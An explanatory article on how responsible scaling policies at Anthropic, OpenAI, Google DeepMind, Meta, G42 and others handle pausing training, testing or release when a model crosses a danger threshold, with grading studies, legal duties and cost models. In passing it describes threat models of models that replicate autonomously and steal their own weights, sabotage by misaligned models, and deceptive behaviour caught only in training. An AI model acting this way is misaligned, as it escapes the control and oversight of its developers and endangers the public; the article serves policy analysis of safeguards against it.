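# Pausing or preparing safeguards when an AI model crosses a danger threshold: the trade-off in responsible scaling policies

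## What does a responsible scaling policy require when a test finds a dangerous capability?

A responsible scaling policy is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's published rules for which safeguards it must have before further training or release, based on its models' dangerous capabilities. As its models improve, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards. Safeguards include filters against misuse, monitoring, and security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. If a model reaches the threshold and the safeguards are not ready, the developer pauses training, testing, internal use or release until a stated condition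 holds.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, is the founding text for these policies. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It was then part of the Alignment Research Center and was called ARC Evals until that December. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also announced the first such policy at a major AI company and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Other developers followed with policies under different names, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR counted twelve companies with such policies in the December 2025 update of its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

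At the British AI Safety Summit that November, Anthropic's chief executive gave a reason to write the rules before anyone needs them. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) pointed out that AI's overall improvement is predictable but the arrival of any specific skill, including a dangerous one, is not. A developer can therefore find that it has built something hazardous before it has decided what to do about it.

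### The pause as a fallback

METR listed five components of a good policy. Limits are the specific observations that would show it is unsafe, or might well be unsafe, to keep making models more capable. Protections are the safeguards the developer needs to contain a catastrophe. Evaluation is the procedure for catching early warning signs promptly. Response is what the developer does when a model exceeds the limits. Accountability covers how staff and outsiders can check that the developer follows the policy, and how the developer avoids changing it hastily or secretly.

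METR says a developer should be prepared to pause further capability improvements if a model goes past the limits and "it's not possible to improve protections quickly". A developer can therefore continue if its safeguards are already running when the model crosses the threshold, or if it can install them at short notice, though METR gives no figure for "quickly". The scheme's stated aim is to keep protective measures ahead of dangerous capabilities, and a pause is the response when that aim has failed.

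These policies rest on if-then commitments, which have the same structure. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs more time to prepare them.

Other sources place the pause differently or leave it out. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* defines the term as a halt to development or release until safeguards are in place. Another post, *Responsible scaling policy TLDR*, puts the pause first because it gives a developer a better chance of finding adequate safeguards. In the example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer whose model can meaningfully assist novices with weapons of mass destruction strengthens security, access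 controls and monitoring, but does not pause.

If the safeguards are ready when a test finds a dangerous capability, a "halt until they are in place" lasts no time, and the strict definition and Karnofsky's give the same result. The disagreement is over whether developers can prepare safeguards in advance. *Responsible scaling policy TLDR* includes the claim that it is too early to say which safeguards work well, and a developer that does not know what it needs cannot have it ready early. METR accepted that this would be true of some capabilities. For a model that could cause human extinction, or automate AI research and so bring such a model closer, the safeguards might depend on advances in basic science whose timing nobody can predict, and METR wrote that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause. The fallback design suits dangers for which people know roughly what safeguards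 they need.

This kind of commitment also suits protection that takes a long time to build. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argued that if quick, cheap measures can remove a risk, nobody needs such a commitment, because the developer can install them as soon as the danger looks at all plausible. His examples of protections that are hard to build are models that reliably refuse harmful requests even under determined manipulation, weights that resist theft by well-resourced attackers with inside help, and assurance that a model will not seek power against its developers' wishes. He also looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of doing more than $100 billion of damage to society, or a substantial likelihood of doing more than $10 billion.

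Responsible scaling policies are triggered by a finding about what a model can do, which stands in for a judgement about how much harm it would cause. Other industries set limits on risk directly. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered this approach for AI and concluded that estimates of risk are still too unreliable to be the main basis for the decision. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

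### Which missing safeguard stops which activity

METR uses biological weapons as an example. Today someone with enough expertise could probably build a dangerous weapon and perhaps start a pandemic. A future language model might make that expertise widely available by walking a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols in detail. METR says the developer of a model that can do this must ensure that no user can get its help with such a weapon, through usage restrictions, monitoring or very reliable refusals. The developer's information security must also be strong enough that no malicious actor can steal the weights or otherwise get around those restrictions.

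If the misuse safeguard is missing, the developer must not deploy the model. METR included internal deployment in this restriction, because "users" in its example means staff as well as customers. An employee with an unguarded model could get the same advice from it as a terrorist could.

If the weights are instead poorly secured, holding back the release does not help, since a thief can steal an unreleased model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not help much either once the weights are stolen, because anyone who holds them can undo that training, as Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment primer. In METR's example, the developer therefore secures the existing weights as well as it can and builds no further models with such capabilities until its security is sufficient. METR's one-line summary of the example is stricter and requires strong security before the developer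 builds even the first such model. The fuller text covers the case in which that model already exists.

The Emirati company G42 summarizes the scheme in its own policy, which METR quotes. If G42 cannot reach the necessary level of deployment safeguards, it must restrict the model's deployment, and if it cannot reach the necessary level of security, it must pause further development. Other companies' wording is often looser and can change. *Silent Revision* (2026) documents how Anthropic replaced its early commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

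"Pause" can thus mean several different things, and a developer may stop one activity while the rest go on.

Pausing release keeps the model from customers. This addresses the risk that outsiders will elicit the dangerous capability, and the developer can keep using and improving the model internally.

A pause on internal use goes further, and it matters most for dangers that don't depend on an outside user. METR's second example was a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, which means it can acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles in the wild. Such a model might steal its own weights. METR suggested that the developer restrict it to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or do both. California's Senate Bill 53 also treats internal use as a separate decision, requiring large developers to describe how they review their safeguards before they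 release a model "or use it extensively internally".

A pause on training stops the developer from making a more capable model. The usual reason for one is weak security. METR adds in its survey that developers can detect and correct some faults, including deceptive behaviour by the model, only during training, so continuing without the right safeguards is especially risky.

Testing is a special case. To learn what a determined attacker could extract, developers remove the model's refusals before they test it, and OpenAI's framework calls for a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. A capability evaluation therefore runs the model with much of its protection off. A developer that doubts the security of its test environment has a reason to stop testing, but stopping also means losing the warnings on which every other decision depends. METR's 2023 post contains no provision for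 a pause on testing. Magic, a company that builds coding models, has a rule that if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its dangerous-capability tests are ready, it halts further development until they are. By the same reasoning, a developer that stops testing for long should also stop training.

### How long a pause lasts

Whichever activity stops, the length of the stop depends on two dates. Count from today, and let *c* be the number of months until a model reaches the capability threshold and *s* the number of months until the safeguards are in use. Then

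length of the pause = *s* − *c* if *s* is greater than *c*, and zero otherwise.

The pause lasts from when the model gains the dangerous capability until the required safeguards are ready. If the safeguards are ready first, the developer doesn't have to pause, however strict the policy is.

Suppose a developer needs nine more months to finish its safeguards and expects its models to reach the threshold in six. If both estimates hold, it works on the safeguards for six months while training continues, then pauses for three months to finish them. If it had started the same work three months ago, it would not have to pause. Starting five months ago would also have avoided a pause, and the extra two months would only help if the capability arrived earlier than forecast or the safeguards took longer. On the original schedule, the pause grows by a month for each month that the safeguards slip or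 the capability arrives early.

The nine months are the lead time between starting work on a safeguard and having it in use. Karnofsky had this kind of planning in mind when he described the uses of an if-then commitment. A company that expects the dangerous capability in *N* years can work back from that date and staff its security and misuse teams to be ready by then. Different safeguards have different lead times, so a company may have to pause a model's training for a long time but not its release, or the reverse.

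Real developers do not know either number. The date of the capability is uncertain for the reason Amodei gave, and tests can mislead. METR worried about metrics that would miss early warnings or constantly raise false alarms. Karnofsky expected that keeping the commitment would probably mean pausing development at the first warning signs, before the capability was fully present. He also noted that one safeguard, getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably without refusing nearly everything, was an open research problem, with no guarantee of when it would be solved.

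Much of the early disagreement over these policies came from different beliefs about when dangerous capabilities would arrive and when adequate safeguards would be ready. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 percent. He thought that adequate information security could take years to build, and that even decades might not be enough to develop the science of keeping advanced systems under control. Those estimates imply a very long pause starting immediately, and he wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. (He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.) Someone who thinks the dangerous capabilities are decades away, or imaginary, expects no pause. Both can support the same promise to pause if dangerous capabilities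 arrive before the safeguards, because each expects the evidence to support their view. METR presented this as a main attraction of the policies, and Karnofsky supported them partly because he thought a far broader coalition would accept a pause under stated conditions than an immediate one.

### Two claims about the required pause

People can agree on the form of the promise and still disagree about whether the pause does any good. In its September 2023 announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that its policy implicitly required it to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. It argued that this "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", since solving them would allow it to scale further.

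The first claim, from critics of the rule, is that a required pause causes needless delay. METR itself expected the ability to help with biological weapons to come alongside very beneficial abilities, for instance in medical research, and a pause holds up both. If the test was a false alarm, the delay prevents no harm. Even if the alarm is real, the hypothetical developer could have avoided its three idle months by starting work on safeguards earlier, and critics think developers should focus on that early work. METR also allowed an exception for developers whose reckless rivals continue regardless.

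The second claim is that the threat of a pause makes developers start work on safeguards early. Amodei advised other companies to set the expectation that a missed safety deadline "directly impacts the company's ability to continue training models and ship products on time". He reported that Anthropic's security, misuse and testing teams had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next level of capability. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, two months after it adopted the policy, and he did not compare the teams' actions with what they would have done otherwise. If the claim is right, the nine months in the example should depend on how seriously managers take the threat. Without the rule, they might have been twelve. If managers believed the threat, they might shrink to six, and the developer would reach the threshold with its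 safeguards in use and would not have to pause.

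## What do the policies say about pausing?

The threat of a pause can work on managers only if the policy actually provides for a pause. The companies' policies differ considerably on this, and they keep changing. Anthropic's has gone through nine versions since September 2023 and no longer contains the promise that made the first version famous.

### Anthropic from version 1.0 to version 2.2

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary from 2023, put the Claude models of the time at ASL-2. Models at this level show early signs of dangerous abilities, but their advice is too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine finds. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic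 misuse or shows a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined.

If safeguards fell behind, Anthropic was to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both. The summary defined scaling as any broad increase in capabilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms, so training a broadly more capable model of the same size also counted. The pause barred the company from moving to the next level, but it could keep working below that level and using the strongest models from the level it had already secured, including to build the next level's safeguards.

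Anthropic's policy included an exception from the start, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". It gave the example of an imminent global catastrophe caused by a bad actor's reckless scaling, which AI could help defend against. Version 2.0, of October 15, 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It undertook to press the American government for regulation if it did so. Williams and Freund conclude that this escape clause, which was in a footnote, made all the commitments conditional in principle.

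Anthropic's promise to stop training stayed fairly firm through version 2.2 of its policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read that version as committing the company to pause the training of more capable models and, as a last resort, to withdraw a released model. For release decisions, they found only a softer promise to act promptly on interim risk, the same change of wording that *Silent Revision* documents. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision.

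A company can also make a pause less likely by changing what counts as adequate safeguards, without changing the pause clause. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Previously the footnote had excluded only insiders who were both. Anthropic called the revision minor, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. In the earlier formula, a narrower standard makes *s* smaller without any more work. Nobody outside the company knows whether the older wording would have forced a delay.

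The March 2025 revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs, and split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels. Each new threshold added a point at which a pause could be required.

### What Anthropic's current text requires

Anthropic replaced its whole policy on February 24, 2026. Until then, it had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 has no such sentence. Anthropic's main reason was that a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors were lax, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise only if other companies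 do the same or it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, and that version appears to still be in force in December. The policy centers on a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, one column summarizes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and another gives its recommendations for the whole industry.

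The two columns are nearly the same at the lowest threshold, where a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It expects to meet the industry standard continuously but does not guarantee it.

The two columns differ where a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. Under the industry column, developers should make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security roughly in line with SL4, a standard from the research institute RAND that is meant to stop theft by states. In the company column, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider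 range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. That column does not require Anthropic to wait until it reaches SL4, even if the danger calls for SL4 and the company has only ASL-3.

The threshold for sabotage by misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, adds no requirement to pause either. Anthropic will report on its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

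The last threshold is automated research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, the doubled year brings an 81-fold gain. Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and published risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. Again, the company column includes no instruction to stop if this work is unfinished. The industry column is much more demanding. It includes a strong argument that malicious insiders with the fullest access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, which would require Anthropic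 to restrict even its own chief executive.

Anthropic therefore has to delay a model only when it holds itself to the recommendations in the industry column, which it says it cannot do "unilaterally and unconditionally". In an appendix, it commits to following them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. Williams and Freund add the case in which Anthropic has a clear lead. In either case, Anthropic would, by implication, have to delay a model for which it cannot yet make the strong argument.

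In every other situation a delay is optional. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training for its next model from November to January as a proactive step. This looks like a use of that freedom. Williams and Freund also note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the plans in its own column.

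In Anthropic's policy, disclosure now serves much of the purpose that pausing used to serve. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must address any gap between the safeguards it has and those it recommends for the industry. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its models add little to the risk that others already pose, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists one goal, an internal method for finding ways around its misuse filters, as completed on October 6, almost three months early. The policy would not have required Anthropic to stop anything if it had missed the date.

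Version 3.0 also removed the threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, leaving only the more demanding one for automated research. Under the old text, if a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that it had dealt with the most relevant risks from misaligned goals. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic determined that its newest model had not reached this threshold but added that it was becoming harder to be confident of this.

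People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The critic Nathan Calvin, as relayed by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accuses it of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Williams and Freund disliked the change but were less alarmed than others, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and because the policy had an escape clause. A commenter on Karnofsky's forum post *responsible scaling policy v3* rejects the idea that the promise had always depended on rivals. The commenter says the old policy read as unconditional and Anthropic staff had never told them otherwise. The 2023 wording supports the commenter, since its exception covered only an extreme emergency. From October 2024, the policy's footnotes included the condition about rivals.

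### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. At High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This instruction is more direct than anything in Anthropic's current policy. However, Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI described the security required at High in detail, but not the security required at Critical, so if OpenAI halted development, it would still have to write the standard for resuming.

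Some triggers would also come late. One test for AI self-improvement is whether the company can produce a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Three months at that pace would bring as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 rate. If the company waited for this measure alone, it would halt only after much of the acceleration had happened.

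OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Like Anthropic's old policy, OpenAI's framework also lets the company consider competitors' practices when judging whether its safeguards are adequate.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had concluded its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI also said that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. A new rule, already in force at the time, requires close monitoring of OpenAI's most capable models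 during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The framework's halt depends on what a model is found to be able to do, but the new rule requires a safeguard during training whatever the capability tests find. OpenAI did not release a replacement text with the announcement, and it is unclear whether it has since published one.

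Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the least committal of the three. If a model reaches one of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and the available safeguards are not enough, Google DeepMind may put deployment or further development on hold, but the framework does not require it to.

Stelling and colleagues compared version 2.0 of this framework with version 3.0, from September 2025, and found the later text looser in several places relevant to pausing. Version 2.0 defined one research threshold as substantially accelerating progress, for example doubling it, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Version 2.0 named three internal councils responsible for decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 also allows Google DeepMind to justify a deployment by showing that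 it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Each of these edits might be sensible on its own, but together they make it harder for an outsider to say that Google DeepMind should have paused and didn't.

### Two firmer halt clauses

Stelling and colleagues judged in 2025 that Meta's framework clearly commits the company to stop development if its safeguards fail. But the commitment covers only models that "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has listed. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, the commitment does not apply, however dangerous the attack is.

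G42's rule has no such comparison. The company must pause further development if it cannot reach the required level of security. G42 is also much further from the frontier of AI development, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

| Who | Trigger | What stops | What restarts it | Who decides |
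|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Model reaches a threshold without the required safeguards | Training of more capable models; released models withdrawn as a last resort | Required safeguards in place | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No strong argument for safety at a threshold, and either rivals meet the industry standard or Anthropic has a clear lead | Development or release, by implication | A strong argument, or a change in the position relative to rivals | Anthropic; board and Trust approve the Risk Report if the decision relies on marginal risk |
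| OpenAI (2025) | Critical capability | Further development | Safeguards and security specified to a Critical standard | Leadership; the board can reverse it |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Critical Capability Level reached and safeguards insufficient | Deployment or development, at the company's discretion | Adequate safeguards | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Meta (as graded in 2025) | Model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and safeguards fail | Development | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate levels" | Company leadership |
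| G42 (as graded in 2025) | Required security level not reached | Further development | Required security level reached | Frontier AI Governance Board and executives |

### How the policies scored

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is a policy to put development on hold. For full marks, a company must commit to pausing development, deployment or both whenever it cannot show that its safeguards meet the required standard, and to staying paused until they do. It must also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

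Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI got the highest score, 50 percent, which on the study's scale means a structured approach with important gaps. G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic got 25 percent, Google DeepMind and the Korean company Naver got 10 percent, and Cohere got 0 percent. The median was 25 percent.

The four leaders fell short for different reasons. OpenAI did not address withdrawing a released model. Anthropic's wording was weaker on deployment than on training, and Meta's trigger depended on what other models could already do. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

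That last score is hard to reconcile with the study's own rule that discretionary language scores lower than a firm commitment. xAI's sentence uses "may" and two adjectives that the company can interpret as it likes, yet it scored twice as high as G42's plain commitment to pause. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so favouritism would have raised G42's score. The study acknowledges that reasonable graders might disagree. Its broad finding that no company has a complete and binding halt policy is more reliable than the ranking.

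The weighting matters too. The hold criterion counts for 20 percent of a group of criteria that makes up 65 percent of one of the study's four equal parts. Its share of the overall grade is therefore

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325, or about 3 percent.

Anthropic received the study's highest overall score, 34 percent, based on version 2.2 of its policy. Scoring zero instead of 50 percent for putting development on hold would have lowered its total by only about 1.6 points. For readers who consider pausing central to a responsible scaling policy, the score on that criterion is therefore the relevant one, not the total. The study did not regrade Anthropic after version 3.0, but it notes that this version removed the unilateral pause commitments. It also credits Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which it had not found with the revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind.

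All these scores measure the wording of the policies, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

### What the law adds

The strictest rule is in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can sign to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, they may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the signatory must first take measures to make them acceptable, which can include keeping the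 model off the market or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again. This amounts to a pause rule for development as well as release. But each developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk in its own framework, so the rule is only as strict as those criteria and the AI Office's scrutiny of them.

California's SB 53 has no equivalent. It requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A pause can become a legal duty in California only if the developer has promised one, and the state has very little to enforce if the framework says the company "may" halt rather than "will halt." Anthropic describes New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, as a similar law that requires developers to create and publish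 a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and the company meets its statutory duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin complains, in the list that thezvi reproduces, that the compliance framework is weaker than the scaling policy and does not bind the company on internal deployment. If that is right, California might have had no power to enforce the old pause commitment even if Anthropic had kept it in the scaling policy.

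## What does each choice cost?

Most of the policies leave a company some freedom to decide whether to stop, so it will compare the costs of its options. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company can pause or proceed without them. It could have avoided that choice by starting on the safeguards some months earlier. Each of these three options has costs, and the company doesn't bear all of them.

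### Pausing

The losses from a pause depend on which activity stops. A pause on training leaves researchers and many expensive chips idle. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that a company can use the freed chips for safety research or to serve customers with its existing models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, similarly proposes that if automated AI research passes a danger threshold, computing power and talent would move to other work, such as serving users and building new applications. People are harder to reassign than chips, because a specialist in training large models may not be much help in building a missing safeguard such as a security system.

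A pause on release costs revenue. The company has already paid to train the new model and can keep selling the old one, so it loses the difference between what the two would earn during the pause, plus later revenue from any customers who leave for a rival and never return.

A pause also makes users wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent. Over three months, that is about 15 million deaths. A three-month pause would cause all of the preventable ones only if it delayed the cures by three months for everybody, and one company holding back one model would probably delay them much less.

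Some safety research needs the newest models. Bostrom expects moderate progress while researchers can study only a system's weaker predecessors, then a burst once the system exists and they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He assumes the burst lasts weeks to months and that progress stays fast for about a year after that. If he is roughly right, a pause on release would slow safety research very little, because researchers would still have the model. A pause on training that starts before the model exists, or a pause on internal use that makes no exception for safety researchers, would slow it much more.

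Chips and algorithms keep improving while a company pauses training, so the company catches up faster when it resumes. This lowers the commercial cost of the pause, but it also compresses later advances into less time. The AI Futures Project notes that companies could stockpile training data during a pause. It worries more about a long international halt, after which a large stock of unused computing power could produce very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed.

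### Preparing early

Preparing safeguards early costs money whether or not the danger arrives. A company might build safeguards to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, then find that the models stop improving before they reach the threshold. It might also prepare for the wrong version of a real danger, for example by securing its weights against outside thieves when the main threat turns out to be a model that copies its own weights.

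Safety staff are scarce, so the largest loss may be the other work they leave undone. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its scaling policy, worries that the company's drive to prevent theft of model weights made it underinvest in duller security measures that protect against many threats. He also reports that the security goals for ASL-4 looked so remote that preparing for them seemed to mean working on projects that would probably fail. These are an insider's impressions, and he gives no budgets or staff numbers, but a company's accounts would not show this kind of loss.

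Some preparation is useful even if the forecast is wrong and a pause happens anyway. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could make companies slow down today with little setup, but that preparation could make a slowdown cheaper and more effective. It suggests choosing outside auditors in advance and deciding what access they would have.

### Proceeding without adequate safeguards

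The expected harm from proceeding is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, times the damage it would do, times the number of months, so even a small monthly risk adds up. The AI Futures Project's example of a rule regulators might set is a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. If the monthly risks were independent, three companies each running that risk for 18 months would together have about a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

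Exposure usually ends when the safeguards come into use, unless the model's weights have been stolen. If a company leaves its weights poorly secured for three months and they are stolen in the second, everyone is permanently exposed to that model, and whoever holds the weights may find ways to make it more dangerous.

### A priced example

In the earlier example, a company that starts on its safeguards three months too late must pause for three months. Suppose each month of pause costs the company 40 units, and starting three months sooner costs 15. The units are invented. Removing the pause saves 3 × 40 = 120, but only if the model does reach the threshold. If *p* is the chance that it does, the early start pays when

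*p* × 120 > 15, or *p* > 12.5 percent.

A manager who thinks the danger will probably never arrive should therefore still start early, unless the chance of it arriving is below one in eight. However, modest changes to the inputs can reverse this result.

| What changes | Early start pays if the chance of reaching the threshold exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% |
| The early work has only a 50% chance of being the right defence | 25% |
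| The early start costs 45 | 37.5% |
| The early start shortens the pause by only one month | 37.5% |
| A month of pause costs 10, because most of the chips move to paying customers | 50% |
| A month of pause costs 10 and the early work has only a 50% chance of being the right defence | Never pays |

If a company can keep its chips in use and its customers satisfied during a pause, it loses less money by pausing and has less commercial reason to prepare safeguards in advance.

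The calculation also assumes that the company would pause. If it proceeded instead, and each month without safeguards carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does 100,000 units of damage, the expected harm would be 100 units a month, or 300 over the three months. Proceeding would then be worse for society than pausing, if society also loses roughly 40 units a month from a pause.

The company might weigh the choice differently, because most of the damage would fall on other people and a company can't lose more than everything it has. If it expects to bear a tenth of the damage, it would lose 30 by proceeding and 120 by pausing, so it proceeds. Preparing early costs 15 and would now save the company only 30, so it is worthwhile for the company only if the chance of reaching the threshold is above 50 percent. It would save society 300, so it is worthwhile for society if the chance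 is above 5 percent. If the chance is between 5 and 50 percent, society would want the company to start early, but on these figures the company would wait.

The cost of the pause also differs between the company and society, though it is less clear which is higher. When a customer moves to a competitor, the competitor gains the sale the company loses, so society loses less than the company does. But users may value a better model at far more than they pay for it, and the company's 40 leaves out that extra value.

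Even a decision-maker who would die in the catastrophe may accept too much risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off danger of launching advanced AI against the dangers that build up while humanity waits. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportional terms, at the same rate as the background danger. If another year of work would raise that chance from 90 to 92 percent, a proportional gain of about 2.2 percent, waiting is worthwhile as long as the background danger is below 2.2 percent a year. For an individual, the background danger includes ordinary death, which is much more likely in a given year than human extinction. Binder therefore concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

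### An economic model of delay

The economics preprint *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a larger danger than a single capability threshold, covering the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Its main numbers come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control over AI. Gan treats these numbers as judgements and points to surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

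In the model, an AI company starts by using half its computing power to make its AI models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. Running an AI model carries a risk every month, and each advance to a stronger one adds a risk that does not depend on how long the advance takes. Pausing development removes the risk from advances while the pause lasts, but the risk from running the existing AI model continues. Safety research also continues, and each month of it at the usual level reduces all later risk by 8.3 percent.

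Gan measures risk as a running total of monthly hazard rates, *H*, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a total of 1.386. The amount that a short pause takes off this total, per month of pause, is

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *A* is the risk still ahead, *m* is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces it, and *w* is the monthly risk of running the current model. At the start of the period this comes to 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117. Later months of the same pause save a little less, and a 12-month pause reduces the total to 0.511, which is a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. That last figure is not a finding. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would match the AI Futures Project's own guess at what good regulation could achieve.

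The formula is more useful for comparing dates. As models become more capable, *w* rises, and *A* shrinks because less of the danger lies ahead. In the scenario, a pause with safety research at its usual level starts to do more harm than good at month 15.9. By then the company would already have a very dangerous model, and what it learned during the pause would help protect it only from the little danger still ahead.

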